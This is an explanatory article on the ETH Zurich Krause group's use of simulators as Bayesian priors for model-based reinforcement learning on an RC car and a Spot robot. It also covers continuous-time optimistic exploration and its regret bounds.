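# Simulators as Bayesian priors: the Krause group's robot-learning experiments at ETH Zurich

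## What problem do the robot experiments address?

Andreas Krause heads the Learning and Adaptive Systems Group at ETH Zurich, which works on machine learning for settings where each measurement takes time or money, such as robotics. His group has worked with those of Stelian Coros and Florian Dörfler, also at ETH, to build methods that let a robot learn a fast manoeuvre from a few runs on the real machine. Jonas Rothfuss, Bhavya Sukhija and Lenart Treven share first authorship of the two main papers. The main test machine is a radio-controlled (RC) car with enough power to drift.

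A robot's *policy* is the rule it uses to choose an action from its current state. Reinforcement learning finds a policy by trial and error. The robot acts, a reward function scores the result, and an algorithm adjusts the policy towards higher scores. This can take too many trials to be practical on a real robot. *Model-based reinforcement learning* needs fewer trials on the robot because it first learns a *dynamics model*, a function that predicts the next state from the current state and action. The algorithm then trains the policy on the model, where trials require only computation. After each run of the policy on the robot, called an *episode*, the algorithm refits the model to all the data so far and retrains the policy.

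Even then, real data are scarce. *The Reality Gap in Robotics*, a survey by Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues (2025), attributes this to expensive hardware, dependence on people and the difficulty of automating data collection. Simulators avoid these problems. Current ones run thousands of robots at once on graphics processors, faster than real time, and simulated falls don't damage hardware. However, every simulator simplifies the real world.

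### Why a policy from a wrong model fails

The *sim-to-real gap* is the difference between what a simulator predicts and what the real system does. Aljalbout and colleagues write the part of it that concerns motion as

$$G_{\text{dyn}} = \mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim\text{real}}\Big[D\big(T_{\text{sim}}(\cdot\mid s,a)\,\|\,T_{\text{real}}(\cdot\mid s,a)\big)\Big].$$

Here $T(\cdot\mid s,a)$ is the distribution of the next state after action $a$ in state $s$, and $D$ is a measure of how much two distributions differ. The average is over the states and actions that occur on the real robot. The survey distinguishes this gap in the dynamics from the *performance gap*, $|J_{\text{sim}}(\pi)-J_{\text{real}}(\pi)|$, where $J(\pi)$ is the expected total reward of a policy $\pi$. Nobody can remove the gap in the dynamics entirely, but a policy that tolerates the simulator's errors may transfer well even when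 that gap is large.

The mismatch between simulators and real robots has mostly mundane causes. Friction changes with speed, and surfaces in contact switch between sticking and slipping. A battery's voltage sags under load, so the motor delivers less torque when the robot needs it most. Real motors also lag, while simulated ones usually respond instantly and in proportion to the command.

Policy training makes such errors more harmful, because it searches for the actions that score best *in the model*. If the model gives a car too much grip in one kind of turn, those turns look unusually rewarding and the search favors them. A policy can therefore do very well in simulation "simply by abusing modeling inaccuracies", in the survey's words, and then endanger the robot and anyone nearby when it is transferred to the real world. Replacing the simulator with a neural network fitted to real data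 does not remove the problem. In *Bridging the Sim-to-Real Gap with Bayesian Inference*, Rothfuss, Sukhija and colleagues (2024) point out that most planning algorithms overfit to the errors of a learned model in the same way.

Errors also compound. To look 50 steps ahead, the algorithm feeds each predicted state back into the model as the next input, so a small mistake at the start can become a large one by the end.

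### The car and its two simulators

For example, Rothfuss and colleagues describe the RC car's state with six numbers for position, orientation and the corresponding velocities. The car takes two inputs, steering and throttle. An Optitrack motion-capture system estimates the state from outside the car, and the computer sends commands at 30 Hz, or one every 33 milliseconds (a later safety experiment uses 60 Hz).

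The car executes each command about 80 milliseconds after it is sent, a delay of more than two control steps. Its next movement therefore depends partly on commands that have been sent but not yet executed, which the six numbers don't include. Two situations that look identical to the cameras can lead to different movements, so the team adds the last three actions to the state. Each action has two components, which brings the state to 12 dimensions.

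Two simulators of different quality accompany the car through the experiments. Both come from earlier published work on the AMZ Driverless autonomous racing car. The simpler one is a *kinematic bicycle model*, which merges the two wheels of each axle into one and ignores tyre forces. In the textbook version, a car with wheelbase $L$, speed $v$ and steering angle $\delta$ changes its heading $\psi$ at the rate

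$$\dot\psi = \frac{v}{L}\tan\delta .$$

The model is purely geometric, so for a given steering angle its car follows the same circle at walking pace and at full throttle, whereas a real car at full throttle slides off the circle. The model is still useful. Treven, Sukhija and colleagues (2025) note in *Simulation Priors for Data-Efficient Deep Learning* that it gets the basic relationship between throttle, velocity and steering right, which a network trained from scratch would need data to learn.

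The more detailed simulator adds tyre forces from the Pacejka model, a curve that engineers fit to measurements. A common short form is $F = D\sin(C\arctan(B\alpha))$, where $F$ is the sideways force, $\alpha$ is the angle between the direction the wheel points and the direction it moves, and $B$, $C$ and $D$ are constants of the tyre. The force grows with $\alpha$ until the tyre reaches the limit of its grip. Such a curve can in principle describe a sliding tyre, but Rothfuss and colleagues state that neither simulator captures the loss of traction and the drifting of their real car.

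The experimenters also use the two models for tests without hardware, with the Pacejka model standing in for the real car and the bicycle model for the imperfect simulator. They know exactly how the two models differ, which makes the results easier to interpret but less convincing than those from a run on the car.

### Measuring uncertainty that comes from lack of data

One defence against exploited errors is a model that returns a measure of how well the data support each prediction. *Probabilistic Artificial Intelligence* (Krause and Hübotter, 2025), the textbook of an ETH course, distinguishes *epistemic* uncertainty, which comes from lack of data, from *aleatoric* uncertainty, which comes from sources such as noisy observations and remains however much data is collected. Moerland, Broekens and Jonker (2020) argue in *Model-based Reinforcement Learning* that a planner needs to know the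 epistemic uncertainty to judge whether a plan is reliable. An ordinary network does not provide this, even if it outputs a probability distribution instead of a single number. That distribution describes noise, according to Chua, Calandra and colleagues (2018) in *Deep Reinforcement Learning in a Handful of Trials using Probabilistic Dynamics Models*, who trained several networks side by side to capture epistemic uncertainty as well.

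The ETH work relies on two kinds of model that do supply it. A *Gaussian process* is a probability distribution over functions whose values at any finite set of points are jointly Gaussian. The user specifies a mean function $m$ and a kernel $k(x,x')$, which gives the covariance between the function's values at $x$ and $x'$ and so fixes how smooth the function should be. After $n$ noisy observations, the prediction at a new input $x^*$ has mean and variance

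$$\mu_n(x^*) = m(x^*) + \mathbf{k}_n \mathbf{K}_n^{-1}\hat{\mathbf{y}}_n, \qquad \sigma_n^2(x^*) = k(x^*,x^*) - \mathbf{k}_n \mathbf{K}_n^{-1}\mathbf{k}_n^{\top}.$$

The vector $\mathbf{k}_n$ holds the covariances between $x^*$ and the observed inputs, $\mathbf{K}_n$ holds those among the observed inputs with the noise variance added on the diagonal, and $\hat{\mathbf{y}}_n$ lists the differences between the observations and $m$. The variance formula subtracts from the prior variance a term that is large near the data and close to zero far away from them. The formula requires inverting $\mathbf{K}_n$, an $n \times n$ matrix, which becomes slow as the data grow.

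A *Bayesian neural network* copes better with large datasets. It has a distribution over its possible weights $\theta$ where an ordinary network has one fixed set. Bayes' rule combines a prior over the weights with the data $\mathcal{D}$:

$$p(\theta\mid\mathcal{D}) \propto p(\mathcal{D}\mid\theta)\,p(\theta).$$

Nobody can compute this exactly for a network of realistic size. The ETH group approximates it with a handful of networks, called *particles*, and trains them together. The average of their outputs is the prediction, and the spread is the epistemic uncertainty. The particles give similar outputs where the data constrain the function tightly, but can differ elsewhere.

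Far from the training data, a Bayesian neural network's predictions depend on its prior. Rothfuss and colleagues observe that nearly all such networks use a generic normal distribution over the weights. This is a weakness because it is very hard to express anything about cars in terms of individual weights. The choice of prior hardly matters with plenty of data, but it matters a great deal with only a few seconds of driving, where a prior built from a simulator could help.

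### The usual remedies

Roboticists already have several ways to deal with an imperfect simulator. The oldest is *system identification*, which means adjusting the simulator's physical parameters, such as masses and motor constants, until its output matches recorded data. Aljalbout and colleagues call it crucial to successful transfer in navigation, locomotion and manipulation. But it fails when the simulator's equations have the wrong form. For example, a bicycle model of a car cannot reproduce drifting with any wheelbase.

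*Domain randomization* leaves the parameters uncertain and trains one policy across many simulators with randomly varied values, so that the policy works for all of them. Rothfuss and colleagues object that this assumes the real system lies within the randomized range, which is not true of their car. Training in simulation works very well where a good simulator exists and engineers have carefully dealt with its remaining differences from the real system. The survey credits policies trained this way with robust four-legged walking on difficult terrain and with quadrotors that beat human champions at drone racing. The ETH experiments address the case where only a crude simulator is available.

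A third approach, which the ETH papers call *greybox* modelling, first fits the simulator's parameters and then trains a network or a Gaussian process to predict the remaining error. This can represent drifting, since the correction can take whatever shape fits the data. The survey lists several successes with these learned residual models, including a network that corrects an aerodynamic model for high-speed quadrotor flight.

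The ETH group finds that greybox models estimate uncertainty poorly. Once the parameters have been fitted, the simulator makes one fixed prediction, so all the uncertainty comes from the correction, which contains no physics. In a small demonstration, Treven and colleagues gave several methods two data points from a sine-like curve and a simulator that produces such curves. The greybox model's average prediction was accurate everywhere, but away from the two points its uncertainty was about as wide as that of a network with no simulator, even though the simulator could not produce most of the curves inside that band. The demonstration is one-dimensional and comes from researchers with a competing method, but the reason for the result is general. Overly wide uncertainty is a handicap for a robot that relies on it to decide what to try next.

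### Two earlier experiments

The idea of treating a simulator's error as a random function goes back some way in Krause's work. Marco, Berkenkamp and colleagues (2017), in *Virtual vs. Real*, a collaboration led from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems in Tübingen, used it to tune a controller with few physical experiments, since each one takes time and wears the robot. They modelled the cost $J$ of running the real system with controller parameters $\theta$ as

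$$J(\theta) = J_{\text{sim}}(\theta) + J_{\text{err}}(\theta),$$

with a Gaussian process for each term. The kernel of the combined model is $k_{\text{sim}}(\theta,\theta') + \delta\delta' k_{\text{err}}(\theta,\theta')$, where $\delta$ is 1 for a physical experiment and 0 for a simulation. A simulation therefore reduces the uncertainty about the first term only, while an experiment gives direct information about the sum. At each step the algorithm estimates how much a candidate test would reveal about the location of the best parameters, divides by the time the test takes, and picks the highest ratio.

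The task was to balance a pole on a moving cart by tuning two parameters. A simulation took about 1 second and an experiment took 30. Over ten runs, the method that combined the two needed an average of 2.7 experiments and 11.9 simulations, or about 93 seconds. The same kind of search without a simulator needed 3.5 experiments, or about 105 seconds. The time saving was modest, but reliability improved much more. The combined method found a stabilizing controller in every run, while the search without a simulator failed to find one in four of the ten. The combined method's final controllers were also 33% better on average, though the four failures probably inflate that figure.

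Marco and colleagues modelled only the final score of a run, which suits a controller with two parameters. A drifting car needs a policy with thousands of parameters, so the group modelled the motion itself. In *Gradient-Based Trajectory Optimization With Learned Dynamics*, Sukhija, Köhler and colleagues (2022) used no simulator and instead fitted neural networks to recorded motion. They had 15 minutes of data from a similar RC car and about 25 from Spot, the four-legged robot from Boston Dynamics. Spot's built-in controller is closed, so outsiders can only send it velocity commands. Spot walks backwards more slowly than commanded, but the obvious hand-written model assumes that it follows commands exactly. On a zig-zag course, the learned model's prediction errors were about a fifth as large as that model's. The team then put socks on Spot's feet to make the floor slippery, and 15 more minutes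 of data were enough to adapt the learned model.

The hardest test was to compute a whole sequence of commands in advance and execute it without any correction along the way. These were the distances between the planned and the achieved positions:

| Manoeuvre | Steps | Mean error (m) | Standard deviation (m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spot, zig-zag, normal floor | 150 | 0.31 | 0.03 |
| Spot, zig-zag, slippery floor | 150 | 0.24 | 0.09 |
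| Car, parallel parking | 40 | 0.38 | 0.10 |
| Car, dynamic reverse | 40 | 0.21 | 0.07 |
| Car, drifting turn | 60 | 0.37 | 0.21 |

These are good results for a drift executed without feedback, though an error of nearly 40 centimetres is too large for most parking. Feedback helps, and when the computer replanned 20 times a second from the car's measured state, the car beat a human expert's lap time on a track.

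So a plain network can learn to predict drifting from a quarter of an hour of driving. Sukhija and colleagues recorded that driving beforehand and used networks that did not estimate epistemic uncertainty. They suggested using ensembles of probabilistic networks to guard against the exploitation of model errors, and proposed having the robot gather its own data, episode by episode.

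## How does a simulator become a Bayesian prior, and how much data did it save?

The ETH method places the prior on the network's outputs instead of its weights, because any car simulator roughly predicts where a car will be a thirtieth of a second after a given command. Rothfuss and colleagues named their 2024 version SIM-FSVGD, and Treven and colleagues extended it in 2025 as SIMPEL. Both build on functional Stein variational gradient descent (FSVGD), which trains a Bayesian neural network with a prior over functions. That prior is usually a generic Gaussian process. The ETH group replaced it with a *simulator prior*, a distribution over plausible dynamics functions.

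### From simulator runs to a prior

Both papers explain the construction with a motor-driven pendulum. A simple simulator computes its angular acceleration as

$$\ddot q = \frac{mgl\sin q + C_m u}{I},$$

where $q$ is the angle, $u$ the motor command, $m$ the mass, $l$ the length, $I$ the moment of inertia, $g$ the acceleration due to gravity and $C_m$ the strength of the motor. This can go wrong in two ways. Nobody knows the exact constants of a given pendulum, and the formula leaves out air drag, friction and the motor's own dynamics.

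The prior models the two errors separately. For the unknown constants, the user sets a plausible range for each, as in domain randomization, and the algorithm draws random values from these ranges. Each draw $\phi$ gives one possible model of the dynamics, $g(\mathbf{x},\phi)$, where the input $\mathbf{x}$ combines the state and the action. The algorithm needs only the simulator's outputs, so the user can use any simulator, including a closed-source one.

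The algorithm cannot compare two functions at every input, because there are infinitely many, so it compares them at a finite set of *evaluation points* (the papers call it the measurement set) that it redraws throughout training. Some points are inputs from the real data. The others are random states and actions, which let the simulator influence the networks in situations the robot has never been in.

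For the missing physics, the algorithm adds a random function from a Gaussian process with mean zero. One sample from the prior for output $i$, at evaluation points $\mathbf{x}_1,\dots,\mathbf{x}_k$, is then

$$\mathbf{h}_i^{\mathbf{X}} = \big[g_i(\mathbf{x}_1,\phi),\dots,g_i(\mathbf{x}_k,\phi)\big]^\top + \tilde{\mathbf{h}}_i^{\mathbf{X}}, \qquad \phi\sim p(\phi),\quad \tilde{\mathbf{h}}_i^{\mathbf{X}}\sim\mathcal{N}(\mathbf{0},\mathbf{K}).$$

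The same $\phi$ applies at every evaluation point, so the first term always has the shape of a simulator run. The entries of $\mathbf{K}$ are $\kappa^2\rho(\|\mathbf{x}-\mathbf{x}'\|/\ell)$, where $\rho$ is a correlation that typically decreases with distance.

The user has to choose the variance $\kappa^2$, which reflects how far off the simulator is likely to be, and the lengthscale $\ell$, which reflects how far each error extends across states. If the variance is very small, the networks stay close to the simulator until a lot of data contradicts it, and if it is very large, the simulator hardly affects them. A long lengthscale suits a simulator that is wrong in the same direction over a wide range of states, perhaps because it overestimates the motor's power. Errors that appear suddenly, as when a tyre starts to slip, need a shorter one.

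The method also treats each output as independent of the others. This simplifies the computation but ignores some physical relationships between outputs. For example, a heavier car accelerates less in every direction.

### Training the networks

FSVGD never needs the probability density of the prior itself. It needs the *score*, the gradient of the log density, which gives the direction in which a set of function values becomes more probable. The score has no formula for most simulators, so the ETH group estimates it. The algorithm draws many samples from the prior, computes their mean $\boldsymbol\mu$ and covariance $\boldsymbol\Sigma$, and uses the score of the Gaussian with those values:

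$$\nabla_{\mathbf{h}}\ln p(\mathbf{h}) \approx -\boldsymbol\Sigma^{-1}(\mathbf{h}-\boldsymbol\mu).$$

This pulls a network's outputs towards the average simulator, and pulls harder where the random simulators' outputs are closer together. If the measurement noise is Gaussian with variance $\sigma^2$, the real data add a second pull of $(y-h)/\sigma^2$ on an output $h$ towards its measurement $y$. This second pull is zero at the random evaluation points, which have no measurements. The sum of the two pulls is the score of the posterior.

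The algorithm then updates each of the $L$ particles. For particle $i$ with weights $\theta^i$ and learning rate $\gamma$, the rule is

$$\theta^i \leftarrow \theta^i + \gamma\,\big(\nabla_{\theta^i}\mathbf{h}^{\mathbf{X}}_{\theta^i}\big)^{\!\top}\,\frac{1}{L}\sum_{l=1}^{L}\Big[K_{li}\,\nabla_{\mathbf{h}^{\mathbf{X}}_{\theta^l}}\ln p\big(\mathbf{h}^{\mathbf{X}}_{\theta^l}\mid\mathbf{X},\mathcal{D}\big)+\nabla_{\mathbf{h}^{\mathbf{X}}_{\theta^l}}K_{li}\Big].$$

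The sum is the desired change in the particle's outputs, and the matrix in front converts it into a change in weights. The plus sign follows the 2025 paper. The 2024 paper has a minus sign, which, taken literally, would drive the networks away from probable functions.

The kernel value $K_{li}$ measures how similar the outputs of particles $l$ and $i$ are. The first term in the brackets moves particle $i$ towards more probable functions, using the scores of all the particles and giving more weight to those similar to particle $i$. The second term keeps the particles apart. For a Gaussian kernel of width $b$, it equals $K_{li}(\mathbf{h}_{\theta^i}-\mathbf{h}_{\theta^l})/b^2$, which pushes particle $i$ directly away from particle $l$ and fades when the two are far apart. Without this repulsion, every particle could converge to the same most probable function, and the estimated epistemic uncertainty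 would be zero.

A Gaussian has a single peak, so it fits poorly when the plausible dynamics fall into separate groups. For example, a car might be on either dry asphalt or ice, and the average of the two describes neither surface. Treven and colleagues tested the alternatives on a prior with two separate groups of functions. The *ν-method*, which estimates the score directly by regression, was the most faithful and recovered both groups, while the Gaussian recovered only one. However, the ν-method's update step took about four times as long as the fastest alternative they tried. They recommend it only when the user knows that the prior has several peaks, and they used the Gaussian in all their main experiments.

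### A worked example

Suppose that at one input the random simulators predict 2.0 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.3, and that the gap has a standard deviation of 0.4. The variances add, so the prior has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{0.09+0.16}=0.5$. The robot then measures 2.8, with a noise standard deviation of 0.5. The prior and the measurement are equally precise, so the best estimate is halfway between them, at 2.4. At that value, the prior's score is $(2.0-2.4)/0.25=-1.6$ and the measurement's score is $(2.8-2.4)/0.25=+1.6$, so they sum to zero.

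Ten measurements that average 2.8 pull ten times as hard. The estimate becomes

$$\frac{4\times 2.0+40\times 2.8}{44}\approx 2.73,$$

where 4 and 40 are the inverse variances of the prior and of the ten measurements together. The remaining uncertainty falls from 0.35 after one measurement to 0.15 after ten. The simulator was wrong by about 0.8, and ten measurements have removed most of its influence.

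A simulator helps at inputs where the robot has measured nothing. Suppose a second input is so far from the first that the gap at one is unrelated to the gap at the other, but changing the simulator's parameters shifts both predictions by the same amount. The single measurement of 2.8 at the first input raises the prediction at the second by $0.8\times 0.09/0.5\approx 0.14$, because it is evidence about the parameters that both predictions share. A generic Gaussian process would leave the distant prediction unchanged.

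### Predicting the car's motion

The experimenters first tested prediction on its own. They trained each method on random transitions and scored it on transitions left out of the training data. A transition consists of a state, an action and the next state. The score was the negative log-likelihood, which penalizes confident wrong predictions more than uncertain ones.

On the real car, with the bicycle model as the simulator, SIM-FSVGD scored better than system identification, the greybox method and FSVGD without a simulator. Rothfuss and colleagues report an advantage of orders of magnitude when data were scarce. The gap narrowed with more data, as expected if the measurements gradually override the prior. Because the comparison includes greybox models, it is the fairest test of the simulator prior on data from the real car. However, it measures only how well a network predicts, not how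 well a policy trained on it drives.

The two papers report different results for the Gaussian process that models the gap. In 2024 the group reported that it was crucial for both the pendulum and the simulated racecar. In 2025, a version without it did just as well on the racecar and on simulations of a greenhouse and of gene expression in single cells. Treven and colleagues suggest that random parameters alone covered enough possibilities in these cases. Neither paper explains the change for the racecar, though wider parameter ranges would have this effect. The pendulum is the only system on which the Gaussian process helped in both papers, and in 2025 it helped there only with larger datasets.

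The next experiments used *offline* learning, in which a person drives the car to collect data and the algorithm cannot collect more. The team fitted the networks to this data, used them to train a parking policy, and then ran the policy on the car. The training used soft actor-critic (SAC), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, on runs predicted by the networks. These runs took the disagreement between particles into account, so a policy gained little by exploiting an error that only one particle made.

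The simulator prior gave the best parking performance on hardware, especially with little data. The variant that used the detailed simulator with tyre forces as its prior matched FSVGD trained on five times more data. This factor of five does not apply to the crude bicycle model.

### Twenty episodes of parking

In the best-known experiment, the car had to learn online, starting with no data. The task was to spin 180° and stop at a target about 2 metres away, which usually involves a drift that the bicycle model cannot represent. The team again trained the policies with SAC and allowed 20 episodes of 100 steps each. That is 2,000 transitions, or about 67 seconds of driving at 30 Hz, not counting the time to reset the car and retrain. The task had no safety limits.

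With the simulator prior, the car drove close to the target in the first episode and parked almost perfectly by the tenth. Without it, the car did not move in the first episode and was driving away from the target in the tenth. The prior roughly halved the number of episodes needed, both on hardware and in simulation.

The abstract of the 2024 paper compares this with the "state of the art", but the only competitor in the online experiment was FSVGD, the same kind of network without the simulator. This comparison isolates the effect of the simulator, but it does not show that a Bayesian prior is the best way to use one, because the team did not run greybox models, system identification or domain randomization online. In the first episode, the computer had no real data, so the car's good start came entirely from the simulator, and other methods that use the same simulator might have started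 just as well. Comparing the methods on later episodes, where the car has to learn how it drifts, would be more informative.

The 2025 paper also reports a halving. Its account of the car experiment matches the earlier paper's, including what happened in episodes one and ten, so it appears to describe the same runs and does not count as a replication.

*SOMBRL* (Sukhija, Sferrazza and colleagues, 2025), a later paper by the same group, repeated the parking task with the same set-up and showed how much the result depends on the reward. The simulated experiments started with the original *dense* reward, which gives the policy credit for partial progress, and gradually made it *sparser*, so that only states near the goal earned reward. SIM-FSVGD performed worse as the reward became sparser. On the real car with a sparse reward, it succeeded in only one of five attempts. In the other four, the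 car learned to stay where it was.

The cause is the way SIM-FSVGD chooses a policy. It picks the one with the highest average reward across the plausible models, and so has no reason to try something merely to learn from it. Sukhija and colleagues added a bonus for uncertainty, replacing the reward $r(s,a)$ with

$$r(s,a)+\lambda\,\|\boldsymbol\sigma(s,a)\|,$$

where $\boldsymbol\sigma$ is the epistemic uncertainty of the prediction and $\lambda$ sets the size of the bonus. With this change the car learned to park within 20 episodes. Under the dense reward in simulation, the bonus made little difference. The simulator prior can therefore point the car in roughly the right direction, but it is not a substitute for exploration when the reward gives no guidance.

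### A four-legged robot with an arm

The most substantial test on another robot comes from Coros's side of the collaboration, without Krause as an author. In *Learning More With Less*, Hoffman, Li and colleagues (2025) applied SIM-FSVGD to Spot, this time with an arm. They aimed to move the gripper along an ellipse and a helix, using the legs and the arm together. A rough prior suits Spot well because its controller is closed.

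The team wrote a simple model with 24 parameters. Its core is the assumption that each velocity $v$ approaches the commanded velocity $u$ gradually,

$$v_{t+1}=\alpha v_t+(1-\alpha)u_t+\beta,$$

where $\alpha$ sets the lag and $\beta$ is a constant offset. Further terms describe how the gripper moves when the body walks or turns. A person steered the robot with a game controller and a 3D mouse while the computer recorded 15 transitions per second. The team then trained five small networks, with 64 random evaluation points and 256 prior samples at a time. They assumed a gap with a fifth of the scale and five times the lengthscale of the generic prior in their FSVGD baseline, so they expected the simulator's errors to be fairly small and smooth.

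They compared SIM-FSVGD with FSVGD and with the hand-written model after fitting its parameters, using training sets of up to 5,000 transitions and three random seeds. SIM-FSVGD tracked both shapes more accurately than either at every training-set size. On the ellipse with 2,000 transitions, FSVGD's average error was 147% higher than SIM-FSVGD's, and the fitted model's was 153% higher. FSVGD with 5,000 transitions still did worse than SIM-FSVGD with 1,000, so the simulator, though crude this time, again reduced the data needed by a factor of at least five.

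The saving in actual driving time is less certain. Hoffman and colleagues drew the training sets at random from their recordings, so 1,000 transitions contain more variety than 67 seconds of continuous driving would. They also used real data to choose the ranges of the 24 parameters, and the count of transitions excludes that data. They ran only three seeds and included no greybox baseline. The robot did not collect its own data, so the study supports the offline results more than the halving of episodes in the parking task. Hoffman and colleagues add that the motions did not push Spot to its limits and that they did not control the gripper's orientation.

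With 1,000 transitions, the fitted model predicted unseen data about as well as SIM-FSVGD, but its policies tracked the shapes worse. A good average prediction score evidently does not guarantee a good policy, which also limits what one can conclude from the car's prediction results.

### Other ways to use the simulator

A group in Darmstadt made a comparison that the parking experiment lacks. Watson, Hahner and colleagues, in *Tractable Bayesian Dynamics Priors from Differentiable Physics for Learning and Control*, start from a *differentiable* simulator, one that also returns the derivatives of its predictions with respect to its parameters. They find the most probable parameters $\theta^*$ and approximate the simulator around them by a straight line:

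$$f(\mathbf{x},\theta)\approx f(\mathbf{x},\theta^*)+\mathbf{J}(\mathbf{x},\theta^*)^\top(\theta-\theta^*).$$

The matrix $\mathbf{J}$ holds the derivatives. If the uncertainty about $\theta$ is Gaussian with covariance $\boldsymbol\Sigma$, the predictions form a Gaussian process with covariance $\mathbf{J}^\top\boldsymbol\Sigma\,\mathbf{J}$. This formula replaces the sampling step of the ETH method, but it requires derivatives and becomes inaccurate if the simulator's output is strongly nonlinear in its parameters.

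Watson and colleagues then combined this process with a flexible network-based model in two ways. The *residual* version adds a learned correction to the simulator, much like a greybox model. The *function-space* version is closer to SIM-FSVGD and penalizes the learned model for departing from the simulator's predictions. They tested both online for 24 episodes, with five seeds, on simulations of a cart with a pole and a Furuta pendulum, which swings from the end of a rotating arm. The residual version did best when the simulator had the right form, and the function-space version did best when it did not. The second case applies to a drifting car, so the result favours the ETH design. However, both test systems were small simulations, and the learning algorithm differs from the one used on the car.

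The simulator can also supply the policy instead of the model. *What Matters for Simulation-to-Online Reinforcement Learning on Real Robots* (As, Tirumala and colleagues, 2026), a study by Krause's group with Google DeepMind, trained policies fully in simulation and then continued training on three real robots. One was a race car that had to park, which was controlled at 60 Hz and tested with three seeds. Its simulator included tyre forces but modelled drifting poorly, and the initial policy often overshot the target. After 20 real-world trials, the car parked faster and more precisely.

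This approach learns no dynamics model, but it can fail in a different way. SAC relies on a *critic*, a network that estimates how much reward will follow an action. A critic trained in simulation overestimates some actions on the real robot. The policy then favours those actions, which take the car into states where the critic's estimates are even less reliable. As and colleagues prevented this by first collecting some data with the unchanged policy, then updating the policy at a low learning rate and only once for every 20 critic updates. When they updated the policy and critic equally often, learning was unstable and the policies failed to improve on any of the three robots.

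It is therefore possible to get a good policy after a few dozen short runs without a Bayesian dynamics model, at least with the more detailed simulator. The comparison by As and colleagues did not include SIM-FSVGD, and their parking task has a different reward and control rate, so it is unclear which of the two methods needs less driving.

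## What is gained by modelling exploration in continuous time?

The parking experiments divide time into fixed steps of 33 milliseconds. In parallel work, the ETH group dropped the fixed step and described motion with a differential equation. They proved that a robot that explores systematically will approach the best possible performance if it measures at the right times. They ran almost all the supporting experiments in simulation.

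### What a fixed time step hides

A model with 33-millisecond steps does not describe motion within a step, and it cannot easily use data recorded at another rate. A long step can hide motion altogether. For example, a pendulum that swings back and forth once a second looks motionless to a camera that takes one picture a second. Treven, Hübotter and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Exploration in Continuous-time Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, add that a fixed step ties the rate of measurement to the rate of control, and that a car needs less frequent measurement and control when it drives slowly.

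A differential equation avoids these problems. It has the form

$$\dot{\mathbf{x}}(t)=\mathbf{f}^*(\mathbf{x}(t),\mathbf{u}(t)),$$

where $\mathbf{x}$ is the state, $\mathbf{u}$ the action and $\mathbf{f}^*$ the unknown true dynamics. A solver can integrate it over any length of time, so one model serves for both slow and fast control.

A continuous-time model also lets researchers choose when the robot measures, whereas a fixed time step sets those times in advance. Doctors, for example, check a patient more often at the onset of an illness than during recovery, because each check takes resources and the early ones reveal more. A rule for choosing the measurement times in an episode is called a *measurement selection strategy*.

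### Planning for the best plausible case

The 2023 algorithm, OCoRL (optimistic continuous-time reinforcement learning), repeats four steps: plan, run the policy, measure and update the model. The model supplies a mean $\mu$ and an epistemic uncertainty $\sigma$ for every state-action pair $\mathbf{z}$. After $n$ episodes, a function $\mathbf{f}$ counts as plausible if each of its components $j$ satisfies

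$$|\mu_{n,j}(\mathbf{z})-f_j(\mathbf{z})|\le\beta_n\,\sigma_{n,j}(\mathbf{z})\quad\text{for all }\mathbf{z},$$

where $\beta_n$ sets how many standard deviations wide the band is. The planner then chooses a policy and a plausible model together:

$$(\pi_n,\mathbf{f}_n)=\arg\min_{\pi,\ \mathbf{f}\ \text{plausible}} C(\pi,\mathbf{f}),\qquad C(\pi,\mathbf{f})=\int_0^T c\big(\mathbf{x}(t),\pi(\mathbf{x}(t))\big)\,dt.$$

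Here $c$ is the cost at each instant and $T$ is the length of the episode. This is *optimism*, exploring as if the most favourable dynamics consistent with the data were true. The policy performs well if the real system is about that favourable. Otherwise, it takes the robot through states where the model was uncertain, and measurements there correct the model. SIM-FSVGD instead plans for the average plausible model.

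Searching over functions is hard. OCoRL turns the search into a control problem by giving the planner an imaginary input $\boldsymbol\eta(t)$, with one component between $-1$ and $1$ for each state variable:

$$\dot{\mathbf{x}}=\boldsymbol\mu_n(\mathbf{x},\mathbf{u})+\beta_n\boldsymbol\sigma_n(\mathbf{x},\mathbf{u})\,\boldsymbol\eta(t).$$

The planner thus chooses the model's error in each state variable as well as the robot's inputs. For a car with six state variables and two real inputs, it plans over eight inputs.

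*Regret* is the total performance lost during learning relative to the best policy $\pi^*$:

$$R_N=\sum_{n=1}^{N}\big[C(\pi_n,\mathbf{f}^*)-C(\pi^*,\mathbf{f}^*)\big].$$

If $R_N$ grows more slowly than the number of episodes $N$ (sublinear regret), the average regret per episode tends to zero. Optimism makes this provable because, as long as the true dynamics are plausible, the planner's predicted cost $C(\pi_n,\mathbf{f}_n)$ can't exceed the best achievable cost $C(\pi^*,\mathbf{f}^*)$. The regret of an episode is therefore at most $C(\pi_n,\mathbf{f}^*)-C(\pi_n,\mathbf{f}_n)$, the difference between the policy's true and predicted costs. This difference is small when the model's uncertainty is low along the robot's path.

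### When to measure

The regret depends on the uncertainty along the whole path, but the robot measures only at separate moments. To bound the regret, Treven and colleagues had to relate the uncertainty between measurements to the uncertainty at the measured points, which they did for three measurement strategies.

The *oracle* strategy takes one measurement per episode, at the moment of greatest uncertainty on the real path. Nobody can know that moment in advance, so the strategy serves only as a benchmark.

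The *equidistant* strategy measures at regular intervals. Uncertainty can peak between two measurements, which adds an error term proportional to $1/m_n$ when episode $n$ has $m_n$ measurements. If every episode has the same number of measurements, the sum of these terms over $N$ episodes grows in proportion to $N$, and the proof no longer guarantees sublinear regret. If episode $n$ has $n$ measurements, the sum grows only like $\log N$, but the robot takes $1+2+\dots+50=1{,}275$ measurements in 50 episodes, where the oracle would take 50.

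The *adaptive* strategy tries to predict when the model will be most uncertain. It divides the episode into short intervals because, over a whole episode, the real path can drift far from the predicted one. At the start of each interval, it measures the current state, simulates the policy from that state on the optimistic model, and finds when the predicted uncertainty is highest. It takes a second measurement at that time and uses it to update the model.

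The intervals have to be short enough that the real and predicted uncertainties differ by at most half the predicted peak $P$. The real uncertainty is then at most $\tfrac32P$ anywhere in the interval and at least $\tfrac12P$ at the chosen time. A single measurement at that time is therefore taken where the real uncertainty is at least a third of its maximum over the interval, which is enough for the proof.

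| Strategy | Measurements used in episode $n$ | Total after 50 episodes | Regret bound, without common factors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oracle | 1 | 50 | $\beta_N\sqrt{N\gamma_N}$ |
| Equidistant | $n$ | 1,275 | $\beta_N\sqrt{N(\gamma_N+\log N)}$ |
| Adaptive | proportional to $\beta_n$ | depends on the constants | $\beta_N\sqrt{N\gamma_N}$ |

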